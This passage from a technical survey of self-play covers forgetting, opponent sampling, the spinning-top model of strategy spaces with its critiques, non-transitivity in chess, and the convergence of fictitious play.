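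Some recent projects track only combined results against old opponents. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes evaluators that keep playing the latest network against a pool of its past versions and combine the results into a single curve. This is a reasonable check on overall progress, but the curve could rise even if the latest network loses to one particular old version.

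A policy's lowest measured win rate tends to understate its true worst win rate, because taking the minimum favors pairings where the policy was unlucky. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) trained badminton agents by self-play in a physics simulator and tested checkpoints against 30 saved opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing. Near a 50% win rate, the uncertainty is about 7 percentage points either way. A policy exactly even with all 30 opponents would still typically have a lowest measured win rate of around 43%. Replaying the worst pairing with fresh games removes most of this bias.

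In Ding's table, which comes from a single training run, later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but some patches of the table break this pattern, so a policy could be strong against recent opponents and weaker against an older style. Ding interprets these patches as possible non-transitivity, but they could equally be forgetting, since the table alone doesn't show whether one policy could have beaten both styles.

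Measuring forgetting also requires testing against the same opponents each time. Lees and Matiisen's Tablut network won about 70–80% of its evaluation games on each side until round 75. By round 100, its win rate had fallen to 52% as defender and risen to 86% as attacker, while its overall Elo rating had kept growing. The network may have forgotten how to defend, or it may have met stronger attackers, because the evaluation drew its opponents from a changing pool of up to ten past checkpoints. Lees and Matiisen suggest that the rules may favour the attacker or that defending may be harder to learn, but they didn't run the test that would distinguish these two explanations.

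### Keeping old opponents in training

The obvious remedy is to keep playing old opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's hall of fame, from the same period of coevolution research, stores the best individual of each generation and scores new individuals against a sample of these as well as against current opponents. This lowers the score of an individual that beats current opponents but loses to old ones.

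A hall of fame only protects a population against its own past members. In one later experiment, individuals evolved with a hall of fame made steadier progress against their ancestors but lost to individuals evolved without one. A player can beat all its ancestors and still be narrow if they were narrow too.

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) uses a single stored "marker" individual instead of a large archive. A new individual's score combines its result against the marker with its average result against current opponents, and the marker changes only when the new candidates are good enough. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, plain evolution finished further from the equilibrium than it started. The final distance, measured by KL divergence (a standard way to compare probability distributions), was 0.088 without the marker and 0.0005 with it. With 1,000 moves instead of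 three, the marker hardly helped: the distance was 0.0114 without it and 0.0108 with it. Rock-paper-scissors gives a policy no way to recognise its opponent, though, so these results are about cycling rather than forgetting.

The best-known experiment with deep networks is in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged humanoid, to compete in a 3D world. In a race where each agent tries to reach its goal first, training against the latest opponent went badly because one agent improved faster early on and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen old versions was more stable.

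They then varied how old the opponents could be in a sumo contest, where each agent tries to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. For each game, they drew the opponent uniformly at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version. With δ = 1 the agent always faces the latest version, and with δ = 0 it can face any version so far. At version 4,000, δ = 0.5 would give opponents from versions 2,000 to 4,000.

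For each body, Bansal and colleagues trained one agent at each of four values of δ and played the four against each other. They compared agents with equal amounts of training, at 30 points after the first 3,000 iterations, and played 800 games for each comparison. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three, and draws make up the rest.

| Opponents used in training | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
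|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The humanoid did best when it trained against the most recent half of past versions, so the window can be too long as well as too short. That agent beat the one trained against only the latest version in 59% of their games and lost 13%. The ant did best with the whole history. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing, whereas an untrained ant in a small ring is still a decent opponent.

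The evidence that sampling old opponents works better is less clear-cut than summaries usually suggest. The humanoid trained on its whole history lost about as often as the one trained on the latest version. For the ant, three of the four settings gave almost the same results. Each row is also based on one agent per body, and Bansal and colleagues note that different random seeds often produced somewhat different behaviour.

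The experiment doesn't measure forgetting directly either, because the agents played each other and never earlier versions of themselves. Older opponents could have helped by preserving old skills, keeping one side from getting too far ahead, or adding variety. Karthikeyan and Pant also point out that the study didn't measure exploitability. Bansal and colleagues did find that long training could produce policies that beat their usual opponents but did badly against opponents from a different run. Training three policies together, each against the current and past versions of all three, helped the humanoid a lot but made little difference to the ant.

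Ding's comparison of badminton agents is better replicated, with five random seeds. For the first 3 million steps, the agents trained mostly against recent checkpoints. Some runs then continued that way, while others switched to a broader mix that drew 70% of opponents from the whole history, weighted towards newer ones. The runs that continued stopped improving at around 3 million steps, while the runs that switched kept improving until 5 or 6 million. Individual seeds varied, but the average gap was clear. The broader mix also used hand-written opponents in 10% of games, up from 5% in the first stage, so the old checkpoints may not account for all of the difference.

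### When old opponents don't help

Games against old opponents use up training time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares current-policy self-play with sampling opponents from past checkpoints in a card game where players race to get rid of their hands. On a small training budget, current-policy self-play did slightly better in all three evaluations, with win rates of 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5%, compared with 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6% for checkpoint sampling. The paper attributes this to many games against old checkpoints repeating lessons the policy has already learned, though it says the added variety might help in a longer run. The evaluations didn't use the policy's own past versions as opponents, so they don't show how much either agent forgot.

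Plain self-play does not always forget more than the alternatives. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares three ways of training a wind-farm controller alongside an adversary that corrupts its sensor readings. Two of them, Arms Race and SSP, produced controllers that at some point forgot how to run the farm with clean readings. The plain self-play controller's performance dipped after the first round, then slowly recovered and held.

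The adversaries in that study forgot too. Against a fixed expert controller, the final Arms Race and SSP adversaries did less damage than those from the first round, while self-play produced the strongest adversary of the three. This is a cleaner test than one against a changing pool because the expert stayed the same. The problem with self-play was that its adversary came to dominate its controller.

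The same agent can also improve in one task and get worse in another. *PillagerBench* (2025) tests teams of agents built on large language models in the video game Minecraft. One of them, TactiCrafter, played itself for 20 episodes in each of two scenarios, and researchers tested it every five episodes against a fixed set of built-in opponents. In a scenario where the opponent's strategy had little effect on a team's own score, its average result improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 points behind after 15 episodes. In the other, where the opponent's strategy mattered much more, it went from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 episodes. The test was small, with three repeats and one episode against each opponent per checkpoint, but the results fit the two-weight example, in which practice against one opponent does no harm until another opponent needs a different reply.

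## What shape do the strategy spaces of real games have?

Rock-paper-scissors consists entirely of cycles, and a game in which ratings determine the payoffs has none. Chess, Go and StarCraft lie in between. How much trouble cycles cause in these games depends on where they occur. A training run can eventually get past cycles that occur mostly among mediocre strategies, but if cycles are just as common among the best strategies, it may circle forever at a high level.

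Czarnecki and colleagues propose that in the games people play for fun, most cycling happens among strategies of middling strength. They picture the strategies of such a game as a spinning top. A strategy's height is its transitive strength, roughly how good it is in general, and the top's width at each height is the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, among the worst strategies, wide somewhere in the middle, and narrow again among the best. Czarnecki and colleagues call games with this shape Games of Skill.

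Czarnecki and colleagues start from what makes a game worth playing. People who practise need to see themselves improve and start beating less experienced players, which requires a strong transitive component. The game also needs several styles of play at each level, with different strengths and weaknesses. In chess and Go, for example, one opening may do well against certain others without being better overall. Two players of equal skill can therefore have lopsided results against each other. The researchers expect style to matter less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. There is also little variety at the lowest level, because very few strategies lose to everything.

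### Long cycles in games with many moves

The hypothesis predicts extremely long cycles among mediocre strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games have them. Their proof relies on players communicating through their moves. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Choosing one of eight moves, for example, sends three bits.

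Now take any table of wins and losses between 2^n players (rounded down to a whole number). The theorem is that an n-bit communicative game contains a set of pure strategies whose results against each other match this table exactly. We can build them as follows:

1. Number the strategies and give each of them a copy of the table.
2. Have each strategy use its early moves to spell out its own number in code.
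3. Once both numbers are out, have each strategy look up the result for that pair in the table.
4. Have both strategies follow the same pre-arranged moves to that result, which they can still reach because a win and a loss are both still possible. The strategy that is due to lose throws the game.

Since the table can be anything, we can choose one in which each strategy beats every lower-numbered one, except that strategy 1 beats the last. This makes a cycle through all 2^n strategies.

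To find n, we work backwards through the game. At each position, the player to move picks a set of moves to use as signals. The number of bits the players can send is log₂ of the set's size, plus the number they can still send after the move in the set that leaves room for the fewest. Suppose four of eight moves leave room for three more bits and the other four leave room for only one. Using all eight gives 3 + 1 = 4 bits, while using only the better four gives 2 + 3 = 5.

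| Game | Bits each player can send | Strategies in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 1 (no cycle guaranteed) |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.58 | 47 |
| Go | at least 1,000 | at least 2^1,000 |
| StarCraft, Dota or Quake, ten minutes | at least 36,000 | at least 2^36,000 |

The Go figure comes from an explicit construction. The centre of the 361-point board stays empty, and each player gets 180 points on one side of the board. Players fill their own side in any order they like, and the order encodes a message. There are 180! possible orders, so a message can carry log₂(180!), or about 1,094, bits, which Czarnecki and colleagues round down to 1,000. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and it is Black's turn. Black either resigns or plays the centre point, which captures every white stone.

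The estimate for the video games assumes that the players meet somewhere and act 60 times a second. A player can send one bit per action, for example by either turning very slightly or staying still, so ten minutes of play can carry 60 × 60 × 10 = 36,000 bits.

These figures are only lower bounds. For example, the theorem doesn't guarantee a cycle in rock-paper-scissors, because the first move decides the game, but the game has a cycle of three.

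### Layers and Nash clusters

Czarnecki and colleagues first define the shape for an idealised case, the layered game, whose strategies can be sorted into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Any cycle therefore lies within a single layer. Going down from the top, the layers get larger up to some point and then smaller. Any finite game fits the definition if we put all its strategies into one layer, but then we learn nothing from the layers. At the other extreme, a fully transitive game without ties has one layer for each strategy.

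Real games aren't this tidy, because a weak strategy will sometimes beat a much stronger one that happens to mishandle its style. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser method of sorting, called Nash clustering:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game with all the strategies in the table.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium plays with some probability into the first cluster, and delete those strategies from the table.
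3. Find an equilibrium of what is left, which gives the second cluster, and continue until no strategies remain.

Here is an example with five strategies, where a payoff of 1 means always winning, 0.5 means winning 75% of games and 0.1 means winning 55%. The last column is each strategy's average payoff, counting 0 for play against itself.

| | T | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
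| **T** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| **A** | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| **B** | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| **C** | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| **D** | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.32 |

T beats every other strategy by a small margin, so the only equilibrium is to always play T, and T is the first cluster. Among the remaining four, A, B and C form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Against an even mixture of those three, D averages (−1 − 1 + 0.5)/3 = −0.5, so the equilibrium leaves D out. The second cluster is therefore {A, B, C} and the third is {D}. The cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 form a small spinning top.

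The order of the clusters doesn't match the order of the averages. A and B have higher averages than T because they beat D by a wide margin, yet both lose to T. A strategy can also lose to one in a later cluster, as C does to D in three games out of four.

The method does guarantee that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one. If one player can use only strategies from the earlier cluster, or mixtures of them, and the other only those from the later cluster, the first player's payoff at equilibrium is never below zero. In the example, the player with {A, B, C} plays A or B against D and always wins. This is because the earlier cluster contains an equilibrium strategy for the game among all the strategies that remained at that stage. In a symmetric zero-sum game, this strategy doesn't lose on average to any of them, and they include all the later cluster's strategies.

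A game can have more than one equilibrium, so Czarnecki and colleagues always choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability as evenly as possible. This makes the result unique, but they acknowledge that it may make the top of the shape wider than necessary. One reason is that the rule groups strategies that merely tie. Perfect Tic-Tac-Toe players always draw with each other, so the rule puts every unbeatable player in the table into the first cluster, although there is no cycle among them. The width of a cluster is therefore only a rough measure of cycling.

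### The nine-game test

Even Tic-Tac-Toe has about 10^567 pure strategies that behave differently, too many to cluster, so Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies instead. They studied StarCraft II and eight small board games from OpenSpiel, a library of games for research. The board games were Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on both 3×3 and 4×4 boards.

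For each board game, they built 2,000 players:

- 950 used Alpha-Beta search, which looks ahead a fixed number of moves (from none to nine), and tried to win.
- 900 used the same search but tried to lose.
- 150 used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out simulated games, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations.

Each type of player came in 50 versions that differed only in their random seed, which gave them different styles at a similar strength. Every pair played twice, with each player going first once. After the researchers removed players with duplicate results, an average of about 1,000 remained per game.

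All nine games showed the predicted shape, with the largest Nash clusters at medium strength and smaller ones at both ends. In 3×3 Go, even the strongest clusters contained several strategies, so some variety of style still mattered at the top.

Czarnecki and colleagues ran the same analysis on games invented for research and found different shapes. In the disc game, a large random sample of points surrounds the centre, so the method puts them all in one cluster, and the shape has width but no height. The Elo game, where the difference in ratings decides each payoff, has the opposite shape because every strategy forms its own cluster. Colonel Blotto, played here with ten coins and five areas, gets wider all the way up. The areas are interchangeable, so a good division of the coins works equally well in any order. An allocation of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 coins has 120 orderings, and a player who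 favours some of them becomes predictable. Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker with three cards, has a similar shape to Blotto.

If the picture is right, it helps explain why some projects need more elaborate training than others. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, or starting by imitating human players, places an agent higher up the spinning top, where there is less cycling. Plain self-play may then be enough, while an agent that starts lower needs a larger population of opponents.

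### Does the shape come from the games or from the samples?

The cycles that the theorem guarantees consist of strategies that spend much of the game broadcasting a number and then often lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues agree that humans are unlikely to play this way. They place these strategies in the thick middle because the strategies are designed neither to win nor to lose.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues, one reviewer pointed out that the theorem applies to almost any game with enough moves. Even in a long game whose results were assigned at random, players could exchange numbers and lose on purpose. The theorem therefore can't explain what sets enjoyable games apart. It also doesn't cover how cycling varies with strength, which gives the top its shape.

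The same reviewer asked whether the argument depends on the strategies being deterministic. To beat a deterministic player, you only need good moves along the one line of play it allows. A player who sometimes tries every move tests its opponent's reply to each of them, and the reviewer suggested that in a game with perfect information, a best response to such a player should always be a real improvement. This seems too strong, because the best response to a player who mostly blunders may be to set traps that a good player would punish. But the theorem does cover only deterministic strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues defend this choice by noting that network-based players become almost deterministic as training progresses.

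One piece of evidence about the upper part of the shape doesn't rely on sampling. Czarnecki and colleagues recalculated the theorem's guaranteed cycle length for Tic-Tac-Toe players that search to a fixed depth, and it fell rapidly as the depth increased. But this length is only a minimum, and strong players could still have long cycles that the construction misses. The narrowing at the top has therefore been observed in sampled players but not proved.

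The samples also affect the shape directly, because the width of a cluster is the number of sampled strategies in it. Part of the top will look wide if the sampling method produces many strategies of that strength. The bottom half depends on the 900 players built to lose, and without them the shape might look more like a cone. Another reviewer objected that nobody would design such players in practice, and that a random player would be a more natural floor.

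The StarCraft data have a different problem, because they come from the 900 agents that AlphaStar's training produced, most of which had learned to beat earlier ones. The first agents therefore look as if they were designed to lose, because later agents had trained against them but not vice versa. Cycles appear once training adds agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the data show the geometry of AlphaStar's training and not necessarily that of StarCraft. They would expect a more even sample of weak strategies to produce a cone here too.

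### How much of the shape is automatic?

The reviewer who criticised the theorem also suspected that a table of random results would produce the same bell curve. This is largely correct for one common measure of cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues count the cycles of length three that pass through each strategy, because finding the longest cycle takes too much computation. Each cycle needs one opponent that the strategy beats and one that it loses to. A strategy that beats 500 opponents and loses to 499 can be in up to 249,500 of these cycles, while one that beats 990 and loses to 9 can be in at most 8,910. In any game, strategies with middling win rates can therefore be in far more of these cycles than very strong or very weak ones.

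Cluster sizes are a better test. If we settled every pairing by a coin flip, an equilibrium would use about half of the strategies on average, so the first cluster would be the widest and later ones would shrink. That isn't a spinning top, but adding a little structure is enough to produce one. Czarnecki and colleagues got one from a random game in which each strategy has a normally distributed skill, and the payoff is the difference in skill plus some noise specific to that pairing.

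They prove that if the noise terms are all smaller than half of a number α, no cluster can span a range of skill wider than α. Suppose skill is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and α is also 1. About 38% of the strategies lie within half a unit of the average, but only about 2% lie between two and three units above it. A cluster near the average can therefore contain many more strategies than one near the top.

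This makes the hypothesis more plausible but also less informative. We should expect a spinning top whenever most strategies are mediocre and results depend on skill plus some matchup effects, whether or not the game is interesting. In Czarnecki and colleagues' Parity Game, for example, both players see a single bit that starts at 0. On each turn, a player can flip the bit, leave it alone, or end the game by declaring its value, and a correct declaration wins. The first player can win at once by declaring 0, yet the version with three turns each has a clear spinning-top shape, with clusters of up to 40 of its 161 strategies. The researchers listed every strategy, so the shape isn't a result of sampling. The width comes from strategies that keep passing up a win.

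The reviewers also disagreed about how much the shape matters. Czarnecki and colleagues had concluded that games such as Blotto may pose challenges that are irrelevant to building AI for real games. The reviewer who criticised the theorem objected that researchers use board games as stand-ins for real strategic situations, so if board games have an unusual shape, methods that work on them may not transfer to those situations. That reviewer became more positive after the authors replied, but another still thought the paper wasn't ready. The conference judged the paper borderline and accepted it because its new perspective might lead to other ideas.

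### Evidence from human players

Records of human games avoid the problem of artificial players built to lose. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected over a billion games from the online chess servers Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month. They couldn't observe anyone's full strategy, so they grouped players into Elo rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. The payoff between two bands was the average result of their games, with games as White and as Black weighted equally.

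Cluster sizes and three-way cycles peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020, and in the FICS games too. Most players' ratings also fall in this range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycling is one reason players get stuck there, because they have to learn answers to many styles before they can move up.

A cycle among rating bands doesn't mean that any three individuals beat each other in a circle, because each band averages over many people. Noise can also create cycles between neighbouring bands. If two bands are 10 rating points apart, the stronger should win about 51.4% of games, but in a sample of 1,000 decisive games the weaker would come out ahead about 18% of the time.

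Some pairs of rating bands also never met. Sanjaya and colleagues filled these gaps with the results that Elo predicts, which are perfectly transitive. Such gaps should be most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The method may therefore partly explain the narrow ends and why cycling peaks where there are the most players.

*JiangJun* (2023) applies the same analysis to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again the clusters are largest at medium ratings. Three-way cycles are most common among strategies with win rates between 0.4 and 0.6, but in any game, strategies in that range can belong to more cycles than other strategies can.

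A different method makes these games look more transitive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, broke payoff tables into sums of disc games and looked at the largest disc in each. A disc game is transitive if the players all lie on one side of the centre and cyclic if they surround it. They proved that at most one disc in the sum can be transitive. They found that, in the tables from the nine-game study and its comparison games, Go and AlphaStar were mainly transitive, while Blotto and Kuhn poker were mainly cyclic.

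They use "not additive" to mean that a game can have a perfect ranking that Elo still gets wrong. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 51% of games each, and player 2 beats player 3 in 99%. Player 1 is the best of the three, but Elo ranks player 2 first because it beats player 3 so often. T is in the same position in the five-strategy example. Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each player a second number, which measures how consistently they beat weaker players and lose to stronger ones. Some results that look like cycles when we compare them with Elo's predictions actually come from games like this, which have a perfect ranking.

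They then analysed human games, 4.7 million between strong chess players on Lichess and 1.7 million from StarCraft tournaments. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the largest component was fully transitive. StarCraft was less transitive than chess even when they kept only pairs with more than 200 games. These results are compatible with the spinning top, because nearly all the chess players were rated above 2200, well above the range where Sanjaya and colleagues found the most cycling, and because the method describes only the largest component, so it can miss smaller cyclic ones.

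The number of games played matters in all of these studies. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) simulated games ranging from mostly transitive to rock-paper-scissors and found that the more cyclic a game was, the more results it took for the measured amount of cycling to match the true amount. So if the spinning top model is right, cycling is hardest to measure at the top's widest part, where there is most of it.

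Even rock-paper-scissors looks fairly transitive when players can learn about each other. *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* describes a tournament of 54 programs that played 500 rounds of it per match. The best ones predicted their opponents' next moves. Of the 24,804 possible groups of three programs, 177 (0.7%) formed cycles, compared with about a quarter if results were random. Still, the rankings depended noticeably on which opponents took part, and the correlation between rankings against two sets of opponents was 0.65.

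### Why strong players might form a hierarchy

Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, offer a theoretical reason for the narrow top, which is that similar players tend to form a hierarchy. Suppose we can describe each player by a list of numbers, such as the weights of a network, and that payoffs change smoothly with those numbers. Among similar players, the payoff between any two is then nearly linear in those numbers, and a linear payoff is just a difference in ratings. Halving the differences between players halves their rating differences but shrinks the cyclic part of the payoffs to a quarter. As the players become more similar, the chance of any cycle among them approaches zero.

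This suggests that strong players form a hierarchy if training or competition has made them alike. But the hierarchy would then depend as much on the group of players as on the game, and it may disappear when someone with a very different style joins.

The result also requires the ratings to have a slope where the players gather, meaning that some small change in strategy would still make a player better. At an equilibrium in the interior of the space there is no such slope, and the rating differences shrink as fast as the cyclic part does. For example, in the disc game with a small penalty for distance from the centre, three strategies spaced evenly around the centre have equal ratings and beat each other in a cycle. If we move them a thousand times closer to the centre, their wins get much smaller, but the cycle remains. So the theory predicts a narrow top only if the best strategies are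 at the edge of what is possible, for example because players can't search any deeper or react any faster. If the best strategies are instead a balance between competing styles, cycles can continue up to the highest level of play.

Cebra and Strang suggest that Go's reputation for transitivity may depend on who has been playing it, since the adversarial policies that beat superhuman Go programs lose to human amateurs.

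## How does fictitious play stop the cycling, and how fast does it converge?

Sampling old opponents protects old skills, but none of the sampling rules described so far guarantees that training will approach an equilibrium. The oldest method with such a guarantee is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. George Brown proposed it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published it in 1951.

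Let x(t) be the mixture of all the strategies that player 1 has played in the first t rounds, and y(t) the same for player 2. The players can open with anything. After that, each round has two steps:

1. Player 1 finds a best response b to y(t), and player 2 finds a best response c to x(t). Both b and c are pure strategies.
2. Each player adds the new strategy to its average:

x(t+1) = (t · x(t) + b) / (t + 1)

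y(t+1) = (t · y(t) + c) / (t + 1)

The newest strategy makes up half of the average after round 2, a tenth after round 10 and a thousandth after round 1,000. Naive best-response self-play differs from fictitious play only in that the opponent is the latest policy instead of the average.

Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's players updated their beliefs alternately, whereas players in the modern version update simultaneously. The proof of convergence in zero-sum games covers both.

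### Rock, paper, scissors, round by round

We can follow the process by keeping a running total, for each move, of what it would have earned against everything the opponent has played. The move with the largest total is the best response to the opponent's average, and its total divided by the number of rounds is its payoff against that average. If both players start the same way and break ties the same way, they always choose the same move, so one set of totals serves for both. The best response's payoff is then the exploitability of the average.

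Suppose both players open with rock and repeat their current move whenever it ties for best. Each time they both play rock, paper's total goes up by 1, scissors' total goes down by 1, and rock's total stays the same because rock ties with itself.

| Moves | Last round of the run | Totals for rock, paper, scissors | A best response to the average earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, once | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 |
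| Paper, 3 times | 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| Scissors, 6 times | 10 | 3, −5, 2 | 0.30 |
| Rock, 9 times | 19 | 3, 4, −7 | 0.21 |
| Paper, 12 times | 31 | −9, 4, 5 | 0.16 |

The players go round the same cycle as in naive self-play, but each run is three moves longer than the one before, because the next move in the cycle starts further behind in payoff against the history. The history grows faster than the runs, so each run makes up a smaller share of it. The tenth run after the opening has 30 moves and makes up about 18% of the history, while the hundredth has 300 and makes up about 2%. Each run therefore shifts the average less than the last, and the average spirals in towards the uniform mixture.

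Fictitious play spirals slowly toward equilibrium. Its exploitability after t rounds is roughly 0.82/√t, so reaching 0.01 takes about 6,700 rounds and reaching 0.001 takes about 670,000.

### Deploying the average

At round 31, the average policy plays rock 32% of the time, paper 48% and scissors 19%, and the best response to it wins 0.16 per game. The latest policy is "always play paper", which has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. The latest policy's exploitability never improves, because each new policy in this game is a single fixed move.

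The moves are also easy to predict. An opponent who always plays whatever beats the previous move would win 26 of the 30 rounds from 2 to 31 and tie the other four, when the player switches moves. Fictitious play has no guarantee against an opponent who reacts like this, and in the worst case its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Its average strategy converges because the opponent is also running fictitious play.

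So the mixture is the policy to deploy. Before each game, we pick a past round at random and play its strategy for the whole game. An opponent who knows the entire history still can't tell which strategy is coming. Lazarsfeld and colleagues find the same difference between the average and the last policy for fictitious play on the larger rock-paper-scissors rings described earlier, provided both players start alike.

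In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, we could get an even mixture with less computation by running naive self-play and averaging its policies, since it visits each move equally often. But this doesn't work in general. In the four-move game from earlier, the extra move B beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 0.5. Naive self-play never tries B, so the average of its policies stays at an exploitability of 0.5. Fictitious play from the same start plays rock once and paper twice. The total payoffs against those three plays are −2 for rock, 1 for paper, 1 for scissors and 1.5 for B, so the players switch to B and never leave it. B comes out ahead because it gains against all three old moves, while their gains against each other cancel out. From then on the average has an exploitability of 1.5/t, and the last policy is unbeatable as well, because this game has a pure equilibrium.

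### Why it converges in every zero-sum game

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, however the players break ties. Her proof also uses running totals. The first is the most that any one of player 1's strategies would have earned in total against player 2's past play. The second is the least that player 1's past play would have earned in total against any one of player 2's strategies. Divided by the number of rounds, the first total is at least the value of the game and the second is at most the value. If the gap between the totals grows more slowly than the number of rounds, both per-round figures approach the value, and the players' average strategies then have almost no exploitability.

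The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If each player has only one strategy, the two totals are always equal. For a larger game, suppose the theorem holds for every smaller game made by deleting rows or columns. For any ε > 0, we can choose a block length t* such that the gap in any of these smaller games grows by less than ε/2 per round over a block. We then divide the history into blocks of t* rounds.

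- In some blocks, every strategy is a best response at some moment. Every total was then in the lead at some point in the last t* rounds, and no total can change by more than a per round, where a is the largest payoff in the game. So the totals must still be close together, and Robinson shows that the gap at the end of such a block is at most 4at*.
- In all other blocks, at least one strategy is never a best response. The players never use it, so they are really playing a smaller game, and the gap grows by less than εt*/2.

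At the end of the most recent block in which every strategy was a best response at some point, the gap was at most 4at*. Since then it has grown by less than ε/2 per round, so it is now below 4at* + εt/2, which is at most εt once t reaches 8at*/ε. If there was no such block, the gap is even smaller.

This also guarantees a speed of convergence, though a very low one. Each time we add a row or column back, the number of rounds needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε. Building a game with m rows and n columns from a single cell takes m + n − 2 additions, so the rounds needed grow like (1/ε)^(m+n−2), and the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). Shapiro published this bound in 1958. For rock-paper-scissors it gives t^(−1/4), but the true rate is t^(−1/2). For a game where each player has ten strategies, it gives t^(−1/18), and at that rate halving the gap would take about 262,000 times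 as many rounds.

Researchers usually state these rates for the gap, which is twice the exploitability as defined earlier, so the exponents are the same for both.

### How much ties matter

In the worked example, when the next move in the cycle has the same total as the current one, the players repeat the current move once more, which puts the next move ahead by 1. This overshoot makes the largest total rise by 1 with every run. If the players instead switch as soon as the totals are equal, the largest total stays at 1, the runs settle at three moves each, and the exploitability of the average strategy is exactly 1/t. It then reaches 0.01 after 100 rounds instead of about 6,700.

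Breaking ties by coin flip removes only about half of the overshoots. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) prove in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* that with random tie-breaking, the convergence rate on rock-paper-scissors is, with high probability, no better than order t^(−1/2). If players instead break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they repeat their previous move on two ties out of three, and the runs of the same move are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 moves long. This rule also gives a rate of t^(−1/2).

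Fictitious play overshoots because it moves in whole steps. Harris showed in 1998 that a continuous-time version converges at a rate of 1/t, and he believed the ordinary version would converge at the same rate. But the largest total payoff stays constant in continuous time, while in a symmetric game played in steps it can rise and never falls.

Tie-breaking can also affect which equilibrium the average approaches, if there is more than one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games it never settles on any of them. In his simplest example with strategic content, player 1 has two strategies and player 2 has three:

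| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Any mixture in which player 1 plays row 1 between 25% and 75% of the time is an equilibrium strategy. While player 1's average is inside this range, player 2's best response is column 3. Both rows earn the same payoff against column 3, so player 1 keeps playing the current row until the average leaves the range. Player 2 then switches to a column that punishes that row, player 1 changes rows, and the average drifts back across the range. Moon's theorem applies when a player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of this kind and each of them mixes over all the player's pure strategies. In such games, if player 1 starts without prior beliefs, no tie-breaking rule makes fictitious play converge to a single point.

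This doesn't stop exploitability from going to zero, but it means we can't tell that training has finished by waiting for the average to stop moving.

### Sixty years of a wrong conjecture

In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. The conjecture was reasonable because fictitious play converges at this rate in rock-paper-scissors, many other learning rules reach the same rate, and the continuous version is faster still. Fictitious play does meet Karlin's rate when each player has two strategies, because Shapiro's bound is already t^(−1/2) for those games.

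*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the conjecture for the case where players can break ties however they like. In the paper's game, each player picks a number from 1 to n, and player 1 wins 1 if the numbers match. Ties are common in this game, and Daskalakis and Pan broke them in a way that makes the average converge at a rate of only t^(−1/n).

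The slow run is built recursively. Player 1 repeats one number while player 2 brings the other numbers level with each other. Both players then ignore the repeated number and follow a slow run of the game with n − 1 numbers. The gap from this smaller game adds to the existing gap, and the process starts again.

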